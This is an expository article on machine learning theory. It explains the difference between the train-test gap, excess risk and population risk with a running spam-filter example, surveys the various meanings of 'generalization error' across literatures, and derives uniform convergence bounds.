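# Generalization error and excess risk: why machine learning theory often studies the train-test gap instead of the distance to the best predictor

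## Which risks, errors and gaps are being compared?

The train-test gap and the excess risk are two measures of how well a machine learning model has learned. Both start from the model's error on new data. The train-test gap subtracts the model's error on the data it trained on. The excess risk subtracts the error of the best possible predictor. Both measures come from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a program can learn from examples and how many examples it needs. (Authors have used the phrase "generalization error" for either measure, and also for the error on new data itself.)

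### Data, loss and the choice of predictor

An engineer building a spam filter collects 10,000 old messages, half of them spam, and a person gives each message $x$ a label $y$. The theory assumes that every pair $(x, y)$ is an independent draw from one fixed, unknown probability distribution $P$, and that future mail will also come from $P$. This assumption is usually abbreviated "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

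Real data rarely meet this assumption, since spammers change their tactics and messages arrive in batches. Rosasco acknowledges in the MIT lecture slides *Statistical Learning Theory* that the assumption is "hardly ever satisfied" but says the model has proved useful anyway. Theorists can relax independence without changing the framework much, but they need a substantially different theory if the distribution itself changes.

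A predictor $f$ turns a message $x$ into a guess $f(x)$, and a loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad the guess is. For the spam filter, the natural choice is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. For numerical predictions, people often use the squared difference. The loss also determines which predictor is best. Under squared loss, the best prediction is the mean of $y$ given $x$, and under absolute loss it is the median.

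A learning algorithm takes the training messages and returns one predictor, $\hat f$, from a hypothesis class $\mathcal F$, the set of predictors it may choose from. The class might contain all linear classifiers, or every setting of the weights in one neural network design. The engineer fixes the class before training starts. The standard way to choose a predictor is empirical risk minimization, which picks the one with the lowest training error.

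### Error on old mail and on new mail

The population risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a fresh draw from $P$:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

For the filter, this is the probability of misclassifying the next message. The training error is the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

The engineer can compute $\hat R(\hat f)$ exactly. Computing $R(\hat f)$ would take knowledge of $P$.

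It is tempting to use the training error as an estimate of the population risk. For a predictor that somebody chose before seeing the data, that works, because the training error is then an average of independent draws whose mean is $R(f)$. But the algorithm chose $\hat f$ because it did well on these very messages. As Sutherland (2023), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, explains, the choice depends on the whole training set, so the losses of $\hat f$ on that set are not independent, and the standard inequality for averages does not apply. (The classic way round this is to prove uniform convergence, meaning that training error is close to population risk for every predictor in the class at once.)

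NYU's *Intro & Supervised Learning Framework* (2026), a lecture for a machine learning course, gives an extreme example. The inputs are drawn uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1, the label is always 1, and the training set consists of the points 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A predictor that outputs 1 at those three points and 0 everywhere else has a training error of 0 and a population risk of 1, the worst possible. If the class contains all functions, empirical risk minimization can return this predictor, because no other has a lower training error. If the class contains only constant functions, empirical risk minimization returns the function that always outputs 1, whose population risk is also 0.

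The practical remedy is a test set of labelled messages not used in training. The test error is the average loss of $\hat f$ on them. Since $\hat f$ does not depend on these messages, its test error is an unbiased estimate of $R(\hat f)$, though a second test set would give a slightly different number. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, calculates how many examples a precise estimate needs. The standard deviation of the test error on $m$ examples is at most $\sqrt{0.25/m}$, so it takes about 2,500 examples to bring one standard deviation down to one percentage point, and 10,000 to bring two standard deviations down to the same size.

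Those figures are for the worst case, a classifier that is wrong half the time. If the spam filter has a population risk of 5%, the standard deviation of its error rate on 1,000 test messages is about 0.7 percentage points, so a test error anywhere from 3.6% to 6.4% would be unsurprising. This calculation holds only if the engineer has not already used the test set to choose between filters, because choosing that way would make the filter depend on the test messages.

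The train-test gap is the difference between the two errors of the learned predictor:

$$\text{gap}(\hat f) = R(\hat f) - \hat R(\hat f).$$

If the filter's training error is 2%, its gap is 3 points. The engineer cannot compute this gap because it depends on $R(\hat f)$, which is unknown, and so uses the measured gap, which is test error minus training error. The training error of a given filter is known, so all the uncertainty in the measured gap comes from the test set. With 1,000 test messages, a true gap of 3 points could easily be measured as 1.6 or 4.4.

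The measured gap can be negative. The course notes *Statistical Learning Theory* (Sutherland, 2025) fit polynomials of increasing degree to noisy points around a cubic curve. The simplest fit, a constant, has a mean squared error of 1.85 on the training points and 1.16 on the test points, presumably because the test points happened to be easier.

### The best predictor, and the distance to it

Some errors are unavoidable. Two people can receive the same newsletter, word for word, when only one of them signed up for it, and no function of the text will label both copies correctly. The Bayes risk is the lowest population risk that any function at all could reach:

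$$R^* = \inf_{f} R(f).$$

(The symbol inf means the greatest lower bound, which is like a minimum but also covers cases where no function attains it.) In classification with zero-one loss, a predictor reaches the Bayes risk by outputting the more probable label for each $x$. The Bayes risk is usually above zero, unless the input fully determines the label (lecture notes from ENS in Paris). We assume it is 3% for the spam problem.

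The engineer's hypothesis class may not contain anything that good. Say the best filter in the class has a population risk of 4%. There are then two excess risks, depending on what "best" means. Over the best in the class, the learned filter's excess risk is $5 - 4 = 1$ point. Over the Bayes risk it is $5 - 3 = 2$ points. The larger one splits into two parts:

$$R(\hat f) - R^* = \underbrace{R(\hat f) - \inf_{f\in\mathcal F} R(f)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\inf_{f\in\mathcal F} R(f) - R^*}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

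Here each part is 1 point. The approximation error comes from restricting the class, and extra mail will not lower it while the class stays the same. The estimation error comes from having only a finite sample, and ideally it shrinks to zero as the sample grows. A bigger class usually means less approximation error and more estimation error.

Sutherland's polynomial fits show the tradeoff between approximation and estimation error. A straight line cannot follow a cubic curve, so its error is high in both training (1.71) and testing (1.22), and most of its excess risk is approximation error. The cubic fit has a training error of 0.23 and a test error of 0.34. At degree 14, the training error is 0.00 and the test error is 778,473. The degree-14 class contains the true cubic, so its approximation error is zero and all of its excess risk is estimation error.

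The vocabulary varies a little between sources. The NYU lecture separates out a third term, optimization error, for when the algorithm fails to find the predictor with the lowest training error. The two-part split above counts that failure as estimation error. Sutherland uses "irreducible error" for the Bayes risk, whereas Rosasco's *Learning bounds for ERM* uses it for the best risk in the class minus the Bayes risk. LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning* warns against confusing the two-part split with the better-known decomposition into bias and variance, which holds only for certain losses.

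For the filter, the numbers come out as follows.

| Quantity | Value | Can the engineer get it from data? |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 2% | Yes, exactly |
| Population risk | 5% | Only an estimate, the test error |
| Train-test gap | 3 points | Only an estimate, the measured gap |
| Best risk in the class | 4% | Not directly |
| Bayes risk | 3% | Not directly |
| Excess risk over the class | 1 point | Not directly |
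| Excess risk over Bayes | 2 points | Not directly |

The training error is lower than the Bayes risk of 3%. This is possible because the Bayes risk is the lowest possible average error over $P$, and a predictor can do better on one particular set of messages by fitting patterns specific to that set. The Bayes predictor would make about 300 mistakes on the 10,000 training messages, with a standard deviation of about 17. The learned filter makes 200, which is too few to attribute to luck.

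The last four rows are harder to fill in than the second and third. A test set estimates the risk of one given predictor, while the Bayes risk is the minimum risk over all functions. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) lists methods for estimating it that go back to 1975. One recent family of methods replaces plain labels with soft labels, which give the probability that a message is spam. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) objects that earlier versions need the true probabilities, "which only an oracle would know", and tries to weaken that requirement. Estimating the Bayes risk therefore takes more than a set of labelled emails with some held out for testing.

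The best risk in the class can't be observed directly, for a similar reason. *Non-asymptotic estimates of the minimal risk in statistical learning* (2026) estimates it from the lowest training error in the class and examines how far apart the two are likely to be.

### A useless filter with almost no gap

Suppose that, instead of using the learned filter, we label every message as spam. Half the mail is spam, so the population risk is 50%. The training error on 10,000 random messages will also be very close to 50%. Its standard deviation is half a percentage point, so the gap will nearly always be within a point or so of zero. *Dive into Deep Learning* makes the same point about any fixed classifier, which "generalizes perfectly" but is useless.

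A claim about excess risk means little unless we know which "best" predictor it refers to. The constant filter's excess risk is 47 points over Bayes and 46 points over the best predictor in the first filter's class. If the engineer had allowed only the constant filter, it would be the best in its class, so its excess risk over that class would be zero and all 47 points would be approximation error.

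If 99% of messages were spam instead of half, the constant filter would be wrong only 1% of the time, and its excess risk could be at most 1 percentage point. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* gives this as a reason not to rely on the error rate when one class is rare.

The gap shows an engineer how far to trust a training score. The first filter's score of 98% is too high, because its accuracy on new mail is 95%, while the constant filter's score of about 50% is accurate. Excess risk measures how much better the engineer could have done. A better filter could beat the first by 1 point within the same class and by 2 points with a different one, and could beat the constant filter by 47 points. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024) argues for using excess risk when labels are noisy, because it leaves out the errors that no training could remove. Rosasco's slides answer the question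 "How good is a solution?" with test error in practice and excess risk in theory.

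## What do different literatures mean by "generalization error"?

Most textbooks use "generalization error" to mean the population risk, which is 5% for the spam filter. Information theorists and many deep learning theorists use it to mean the train-test gap, which is 3 points. In approximation theory, statistical physics and one branch of Bayesian statistics, it means the distance from the truth, which here would be the excess risk over Bayes, 2 points.

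### Error on new data

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, introduce the phrase with a story about papayas. Someone new to an island wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good, and has a sample of papayas to learn from. In the simplest version, a fixed rule $f$ determines the taste of every papaya. The error of a predictor $h$ is then the probability that it disagrees with the rule on a papaya drawn from the distribution $D$:

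$$L_{D,f}(h) = \mathbb{P}_{x\sim D}\,[h(x) \neq f(x)].$$

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use "generalization error", "risk" and "true error" interchangeably for the probability that a predictor $h$ mislabels a randomly drawn example. They first assume that an example's features determine its label. In the next chapter they drop this assumption, so two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different, and they define the error as $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)\neq y]$, which is the population risk under zero-one loss.

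With a fixed rule, the population risk is also a distance to the target, since a predictor that matched the rule would have an error of zero. With noisy labels, even the best predictor makes mistakes, so an algorithm can't promise an arbitrarily small error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David therefore change the goal. They call a class $\mathcal H$ "agnostic PAC learnable" (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if some algorithm, given enough examples, returns with probability at least $1-\delta$ a predictor satisfying

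$$L_D(h) \le \min_{h'\in\mathcal H} L_D(h') + \varepsilon.$$

This bounds the excess risk over the class. So a book that uses "generalization error" only for the population risk states one of its main definitions in terms of excess risk, without naming the excess there.

Deep learning textbooks mostly follow the same usage. *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, as quoted by The Pointer in the Stack Exchange question *Generalization error*, defines the generalization error, "also called the test error", as an expected value. The synonym is a little loose, because the test error is ordinarily only an estimate of that value. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh distinguish the two. They define the generalization error as an integral over the distribution of future cases and describe the average test error as a Monte Carlo estimate of it (an estimate from random draws).

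Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* also uses "generalization error" for the true error on the population. It uses "generalization gap" for the difference between the fit on the training data and on the test data, though strictly speaking this is the measured gap.

Statisticians care about a further distinction, between one trained predictor and the method that produced it. University of Toronto's *Some notes on bias-variance trade-off* (2010) has two symbols:

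$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathcal T} = \mathbb{E}\,[L(Y,\hat f(X)) \mid \mathcal T], \qquad \mathrm{Err} = \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{Err}_{\mathcal T}].$$

$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathcal T}$ is the error for a fixed training set $\mathcal T$, which the notes call test error, prediction error or generalization error. $\mathrm{Err}$ is the average of $\mathrm{Err}_{\mathcal T}$ over possible training sets, which they call *expected* prediction error. But the University of Toronto slides *Models assessment and selection* (2005) use "generalization error" for the average.

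For the spam filter, $\mathrm{Err}_{\mathcal T}$ is this particular filter's 5% error rate. $\mathrm{Err}$ is the average error rate the engineer would get by repeatedly collecting 10,000 fresh messages and retraining. The two can differ if the actual training set was lucky or unlucky. A user of the filter presumably wants $\mathrm{Err}_{\mathcal T}$, but $\mathrm{Err}$ is easier to analyse. According to the 2010 notes, cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, seems to estimate $\mathrm{Err}$ rather than $\mathrm{Err}_{\mathcal T}$.

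The 2010 notes have a third variant, "in-sample generalization error", which keeps the training inputs and draws new labels for them. (Statisticians call the gap between this and the training error "optimism".) The notes work it out for least-squares regression with $p$ coefficients, $N$ examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, assuming that the linear model is correct. The average over training labels is

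$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{N}\right).$$

With 10 coefficients, 100 examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the error is 1.1. Of this, 1 is noise that no predictor could remove and 0.1 comes from estimating the coefficients. Someone who uses "generalization error" for the distance to the truth would report 0.1.

### The train-test gap

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, define the generalization error as the population risk of the learned predictor minus its training error. They write $W$ for the predictor, $S$ for the training set and $\mu$ for the data distribution, and they give the expected value of the gap its own symbol:

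$$\mathrm{gen}(\mu, P_{W\mid S}) = \mathbb{E}\,[L_\mu(W) - L_S(W)].$$

The paper defines excess risk separately from generalization error, as the population risk minus the lowest population risk of any predictor in the class.

The gap suits their method. Training error and population risk differ in expectation only because the filter depends on $S$, so a measure of that dependence ought to limit the gap. Xu and Raginsky use the mutual information $I(S;W)$, which measures how much the learned predictor reveals about its training data and is zero when the two are independent. For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound is

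$$|\mathrm{gen}(\mu, P_{W\mid S})| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)}{2n}}.$$

If the engineer picks one filter out of 1,000, by any method, the mutual information is at most $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, and with 10,000 messages the expected gap is at most 1.9 percentage points. The argument doesn't involve the best possible filter, so bounding excess risk would take an extra step.

An algorithm that ignores the data and labels everything as spam has zero mutual information, so the bound correctly gives an expected gap of zero. The gap on any one training set will still be slightly above or below zero, but these deviations cancel in the average. Xu and Raginsky therefore also bound the expected *absolute* gap, by $\sqrt{(I(S;W)+\log 2)/(2n)}$ for the same kind of loss. For the constant filter and 10,000 messages, this bound is about 0.6 points. So even when people use "generalization error" to mean the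 gap, their values for this filter can differ by half a point depending on whether they mean the average gap or its typical size.

Lecture notes from the National University of Singapore use the term the same way in a more elementary setting. They call $R(f)$ the "test error" and write it as the training error plus the "generalization error" $R(f) - R_n(f)$. *Deep Learning*, by contrast, uses both "test error" and "generalization error" to mean $R(f)$.

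Later information-theoretic work, such as that of Perlaza and Zou, still uses "generalization error" to mean the gap. Deep learning theorists often do too. For example, the 2017 paper by Zhang and colleagues that reported the random-label experiments uses the phrase for the difference between training and test error.

### Distance from the truth

Niyogi and Girosi (1996) studied radial basis function networks, which approximate a function by adding up bell-shaped bumps. They define generalization error as the squared distance between the learned function and the true regression function, averaged over inputs. They split this distance into estimation error and approximation error. In this setting, the approximation error comes from the limited size of the network.

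Under squared loss this is an excess risk. Course notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the relevant identity. If $f(x)$ is the true mean of $Y$ at $x$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(Y-\hat f(x))^2 \mid X = x] = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}\,[(f(x)-\hat f(x))^2].$$

The left-hand side is the expected squared error on new data at $x$, and $\sigma^2$ is the part that even the best predictor would have. The rest is the distance to the target. Niyogi and Girosi would average it over $x$ and call it the generalization error. The Carnegie Mellon notes call it the "risk".

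Physicists came to the subject through teacher-student models. One network, the teacher, labels random inputs, and another, the student, trains on those labels. The generalization error is the probability that the student disagrees with the teacher on a new input. If both are linear classifiers whose boundaries pass through the origin, and the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, this probability is $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their weight vectors. A student whose weight vector is 18 degrees from the teacher's has a generalization error of 10%. Without label noise, the generalization error is also the population risk. If noise flips some of the labels, physicists can still measure disagreement with the teacher's original labels, but this is no longer the error rate on the noisy labels.

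Watanabe's singular learning theory is about Bayesian models in which many parameter settings can describe the same distribution, as happens in neural networks. The predictor outputs a probability distribution, and its generalization error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one. This is the excess risk under log loss.

Say that the data come from a distribution $q$ and that the model predicts with $p$. The log loss on an outcome $x$ is $-\log p(x)$, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what actually happened. The population risk is

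$$R(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\,[-\log p(x)].$$

A model that predicted with the true distribution would have the risk $R(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log q(x)]$, the entropy of $q$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$R(p) - R(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] = D(q\,\Vert\,p),$$

and the right-hand side is the definition of the KL divergence. It remains to check that $q$ really is the best prediction. The logarithm is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives

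$$-D(q\,\Vert\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right] \le \log 1 = 0.$$

So $R(p)$ is never below $R(q)$. The entropy is the Bayes risk for log loss, and the KL divergence is the excess over it.

Suppose that 80% of the messages containing a certain phrase are spam, and a filter gives each of them a 50% chance of being spam. Its average log loss on these messages is 0.693 (using natural logarithms), while giving them all 80% would average 0.500. The excess is 0.193, which equals the KL divergence, $0.8\log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2\log(0.2/0.5)$. If a filter gives each message a different probability, the excess is the average of the KL divergences for the individual messages.

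Here too, it matters whether "best" means the true distribution or the closest distribution in the model family. The University of Toronto's 2010 notes use the same divergence to measure how far a fitted model is from the true distribution. Part of that divergence is approximation error, which is the divergence of the closest distribution in the family and is positive if the family doesn't contain the truth. The rest is estimation error.

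Watanabe calls $R(p)$ the "generalization loss" to separate it from the generalization error. The loss exceeds the error by the entropy of $q$, which is unknown in practice but the same for every model. Subtracting the entropy is useful for studying how learning speeds up or slows down, because this large constant would otherwise hide the part that depends on learning. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the loss levels off at the entropy, whereas the expected error of a model that can represent the truth shrinks like $\lambda/n$, where $\lambda$ measures the model's effective complexity.

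### How one phrase came to cover all three

The mathematics of the gap is older than machine learning. In 1933 Glivenko and Cantelli proved that the distribution function of a sample converges to that of the population, uniformly over all thresholds. Dive into Deep Learning presents this as a result about the rate at which training error converges to generalization error. That is a modern interpretation, since the 1933 papers did not discuss learning and the sharp rates came later. Around 1970, Vapnik and Chervonenkis extended uniform convergence to much more general classes, which made it useful for analysing empirical risk minimization.

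Vapnik later asked two questions about the predictor that this method returns. The first is what its actual risk is. To answer it, one can take the known training error and add a bound on the gap between it and the actual risk. The second is how close the actual risk is to the lowest risk in the class, and the difference between them is the excess risk. Vapnik grouped both questions under "generalization ability", so one term covered both from early on.

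Part of the explanation may be that the simplest case doesn't separate the quantities at all. Suppose the class contains a perfect predictor and the algorithm finds one with no training errors. The training error is zero and so is the best possible risk, so subtracting either of them from the population risk changes nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove their first theorem in this setting. For a finite class $\mathcal H$, if the number of examples is at least

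$$\frac{\log(|\mathcal H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every predictor that fits the examples perfectly has an error of at most $\varepsilon$. With 1,000 predictors, 991 examples are enough for an error of 1% at 95% confidence. A reader can take this as a theorem about population risk, the gap or excess risk, and be right each time. Noise in the labels breaks the coincidence.

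It is less clear how the gap came to be called "generalization error", and this explanation is partly a guess. Many theorems have the form "population risk is at most training error plus $B$". An author who uses "generalization error" for the population risk will call this a generalization error bound. But most of the proof is devoted to deriving $B$, which bounds the gap, so the name could easily have shifted from the risk to the gap. Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 paper on algorithmic stability is consistent with this explanation. They used "generalization error" for the risk and proved bounds of this form. In 2017, Xu and Raginsky cited that paper for a traditional way of analysing "the generalization error", by which they meant the gap.

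Work on generalization error also drew on the statistics of data analysis. An analyst who tries many comparisons on one data set and reports the most striking tends to overstate it. The analyst's problem is this difference between the reported number and the true one. Russo and Zou used mutual information to bound this bias, and Xu and Raginsky point out that it is equivalent to the generalization error of a learning algorithm.

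In a 2004 *Nature* paper, Poggio, Rifkin, Mukherjee and Niyogi explicitly separated the two ideas. They say an algorithm generalizes if its training error converges to its population risk as the sample grows, and is consistent if its population risk converges to the best achievable. Niyogi's own usage had changed, since he also co-wrote the 1996 paper that used "generalization error" to mean the distance to the target.

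### "Risk" and "excess risk" are no safer

The meanings of related terms vary too. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, define the "generalization gap" $\Delta_{\mathrm{gen}}$ as population risk minus training error, and add that people sometimes call it "generalization error" or "excess risk". *Machine Learning Theory*, a set of slides for a course numbered CS 446, also defines excess risk as population risk minus training error. So a theorem that bounds "the excess risk" may not involve the best predictor at all, and only the formula shows which quantity is bounded.

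"Risk" on its own varies as well. Kakade, in *Risk vs Risk*, a short note for students, warns that machine learning uses the word quite differently from statistics. In machine learning, the risk of a function is its expected loss on new data. In statistics, risk belongs to the procedure that produced the function, so it includes an average over training sets. It also starts from a loss that compares the estimate with the true parameter. In linear regression, with a suitable measure of distance, that loss equals $L(w) - L(w^*)$, the prediction loss of the estimated coefficients minus that of the true ones. Kakade calls this difference the "regret" and concludes that the natural counterpart of statistical risk is the expected regret,

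$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal T}\,[L(\hat f) - L(f^*)],$$

where $f^*$ is the best function in the class. In other words, it is the average excess risk over the class. Kakade thinks it best to avoid "risk" in machine learning unless it has the statisticians' meaning. Few have followed this advice, and it would be hard to do so now that "empirical risk minimization" is the standard name for the standard method.

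Hsu (2020), in *Discussion on generalization and margins*, told a statistics conference that at least two definitions of generalization error were in use: the error rate on new data, and the difference between that and the training error rate. Hsu added in the slides that "we care about" the error rate on new data, while the mathematics of uniform convergence is good for the difference. Neither definition is the excess risk, which suggests that the discussions Hsu had in mind rarely used the term as physicists and Watanabe do.

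The same disagreement appears on Wikipedia's *Talk:Generalization error*, where editors discuss the article. In 2012 a reader asked what "teacher" and "student" meant in the definition, so the article presumably drew on the physicists' models then. In 2013 another reader quoted a sentence from the article that measured generalization error as the distance between the error on the training set and on the test set. In August 2017 a user noticed that the article defined generalization error as expected error minus empirical error, which is the generalization gap, and asked for a reference.

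In February 2020 a user named Francisbach changed the article. In the edit summary, Francisbach called the old definition "wrong" and gave the expected error as the correct one, citing *Foundations of Machine Learning* by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar (2012) as an example. Another editor then pointed to two publications that seemed to use the phrase for the gap, and asked whether the article should include both meanings. The textbooks support Francisbach's definition, but "wrong" was too strong, because the gap meaning is common in published research and researchers such as Xu and Raginsky define it carefully.

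### When the choice of meaning matters

| Literature | What "generalization error" means | Usual symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Learning theory textbooks | Population risk | $L_D(h)$ or $R(h)$ |
| Deep learning textbooks | Population risk, sometimes under the name "test error" | Varies |
| Statistics courses | Population risk, for one training set or averaged over training sets | $\mathrm{Err}_{\mathcal T}$ or $\mathrm{Err}$ |
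| Information-theoretic learning theory | Train-test gap, often its expected value | $\mathrm{gen}(\mu, P_{W\mid S})$ |
| Deep learning theory | Often the train-test gap or the measured gap | Varies |
| Approximation theory | Squared distance to the target function | $\lVert f_0 - \hat f\rVert^2$ |
| Statistical physics | Probability of disagreeing with the teacher | $\epsilon_g$ |
| Singular learning theory | KL divergence from the true distribution | $D(q\,\Vert\,p)$ |

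Much of the time, the disagreement is only about wording. Population risk and excess risk over Bayes differ by a constant on a given task, so either can be used to compare two predictors. The learned spam filter beats the one that labels everything as spam by 45 points on both measures (5% against 50% for population risk, 2 points against 47 for excess risk). The train-test gap can rank predictors differently because it subtracts each predictor's own training error. The constant filter has a gap of roughly zero, against 3 points for the learned filter, so it looks better by this measure. A claim that one method has a lower generalization error than another therefore remains true if a reader confuses population risk with excess risk, but it may be false if the reader confuses either one with the gap.

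Confusing the gap with the excess risk over the class can also be harmless for empirical risk minimization, though other algorithms don't guarantee this. Xu and Raginsky note that, for empirical risk minimization, their bounds on the expected gap also hold for the expected excess risk. The algorithm picks the predictor with the lowest training error in the class, and on average that error is no higher than the lowest population risk in the class. The gap is the predictor's population risk minus its training error, and the excess risk is the same population risk minus the lowest in the class, so the expected gap is at least as large as the expected excess risk.

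The meaning matters most in statements about unlimited data, such as "the generalization error tends to zero as the training set grows". If this refers to population risk, it is false of every algorithm on the spam problem, since no filter can go below the Bayes risk of 3%. If it refers to the gap, it is true of the constant filter. If it refers to excess risk over Bayes, it means that the algorithm eventually predicts as well as any filter can, which is a much stronger claim. Hsu's slides include a nearest-neighbour method that makes no training errors and whose population risk approaches the Bayes risk, under some conditions on the data. The statement is true of this method if it refers to excess risk, but false if it refers to the gap, which tends to the Bayes risk and for spam would be 3 points.

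Rates of convergence can mislead in the same way. Hardt and Recht show that, for a predictor fixed in advance, the gap shrinks in general like $1/\sqrt n$, and like $1/n$ when the predictor makes no mistakes on the sample. In singular learning theory, the expected generalization error shrinks like $1/n$ even when the data are noisy. The $1/\sqrt n$ comes from random variation in the training error, which would be there even for the Bayes predictor, whose excess risk is exactly zero. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that the Bayesian analysis in singular learning theory is sharper.

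## Does a small train-test gap imply a small excess risk, or the reverse?

With empirical risk minimization, a small gap implies a small excess risk over the class, at least on average. With other algorithms it may not. For example, a filter that labels everything as spam has about the same error on training and test data, but its excess risk can be large. In ordinary classification, a small excess risk implies a small gap if the class is learnable, but this fails in more general problems.

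### The three-term identity

Let $f^*$ be the predictor in the class with the lowest population risk. (If no predictor attains the lowest value, one that comes very close will do.) Adding and subtracting the training errors of $\hat f$ and $f^*$ gives

$$R(\hat f) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(\hat f) - \hat R(\hat f)}_{\text{train-test gap}} + \underbrace{\hat R(\hat f) - \hat R(f^*)}_{\text{difference in training error}} + \underbrace{\hat R(f^*) - R(f^*)}_{\text{sampling error of } f^*}.$$

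This holds for any algorithm and any training set, because the added terms cancel. *Generalization* (2024), a chapter of notes for a course on neural network theory, labels the three parts "generalization", "optimization" and "concentration". Sutherland calls the learned predictor's train-test gap overfitting and calls the sampling error of $f^*$ "underfitting", in scare quotes.

The learned spam filter has a population risk of 5% and a training error of 2%, and the best filter in its class has a population risk of 4%. Suppose the best filter makes 410 mistakes on the 10,000 training messages, a training error of 4.1%. Then the train-test gap of the learned filter is $5 - 2 = 3$ points, the difference in training error between the two filters is $2 - 4.1 = -2.1$ points, and the sampling error of the best filter is $4.1 - 4 = 0.1$ points. These three terms add up to the excess risk of 1 point.

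The gap is usually positive, because the algorithm chose $\hat f$ for doing well on these particular messages. It tends to grow as the class gets larger and as the algorithm searches the class more thoroughly.

The difference in training error is never positive for empirical risk minimization, because $f^*$ was one of the candidates. It can be positive for an algorithm that stops early or is biased toward simple predictors. For the constant filter it is about 46 points, which is essentially all of that filter's excess risk relative to the best predictor in the first filter's class.

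The sampling error of $f^*$ causes the least trouble. The best predictor does not depend on the training data, so this error has mean zero. For a filter with a 4% error rate and 10,000 messages, its standard deviation is 0.2 percentage points, regardless of the size of the class.

Averaging over training sets removes the sampling error altogether:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[R(\hat f) - R(f^*)] = \mathbb{E}\,[R(\hat f) - \hat R(\hat f)] - \mathbb{E}\,[\hat R(f^*) - \hat R(\hat f)].$$

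The subtracted quantity is how much better the learned predictor fits the training data than the best predictor does. For empirical risk minimization it can't be negative, so Xu and Raginsky's bounds on the expected gap also bound the expected excess risk. The excess risk can be much smaller than the gap if the algorithm fits a lot of noise in the training set without predicting much worse on new data.

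### Uniform convergence and the 2ε argument

Uniform convergence, the classic way to bound the gap of a predictor chosen from the data, holds for a class $\mathcal F$ if the largest deviation,

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F} |R(f) - \hat R(f)|,$$

shrinks to zero on average as the training set grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the data distribution. (The symbol sup is the counterpart of inf, a maximum that also covers cases where no predictor attains it.)

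For a finite class, the proof in *Generalization* takes two steps. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound for one predictor chosen in advance: if the loss lies between 0 and 1, the training error is off by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that at least one of $|\mathcal F|$ predictors is off by that much is then at most $|\mathcal F|$ times as large. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

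$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal F| + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 filters and 10,000 messages, there is a 95% chance that every filter's training error is within 2.3 points of its population risk.

Now suppose that $|R(f) - \hat R(f)| \le \varepsilon$ for every $f$ in the class, and that $\hat f$ has the lowest training error. Then

$$R(\hat f) \;\le\; \hat R(\hat f) + \varepsilon \;\le\; \hat R(f^*) + \varepsilon \;\le\; R(f^*) + 2\varepsilon.$$

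The outer steps use uniform convergence, once for $\hat f$ and once for $f^*$, and the middle step holds because $\hat f$ has the lowest training error in the class. So the excess risk over the class is at most $2\varepsilon$, or 4.6 points in the example. If the algorithm only gets within $\eta$ of the lowest training error, the same argument gives a bound of $2\varepsilon + \eta$.

The factor of 2 is slightly larger than necessary. The best filter doesn't depend on the data, so its sampling error needs a bound for only one predictor, not all 1,000. Splitting the 5% failure probability equally between the two bounds lowers the total to about 3.7 points.

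This is why classical theory could treat the two goals as one. A single number $\varepsilon$ bounds the gap, and $2\varepsilon$ bounds the excess risk. Theorists also lost little by relying on uniform convergence, at least in classification and regression. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) recounts results from 1989 and 1997 which together show that a classification or regression problem is learnable if and only if uniform convergence holds. Learnable here essentially means agnostic PAC learnable, with one rate for all distributions. If any algorithm can learn the class in this sense, empirical risk minimization can too. Uniform convergence may explain little about large neural networks, however.

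But the argument needs low training error as well as a small gap. Under uniform convergence, every predictor in the class has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$, including the worst one. An engineer who picked the filter with the highest training error would get the same guarantee on the gap. The gap therefore doesn't help to tell a good choice from a bad one, so the engineer has to compare training errors.

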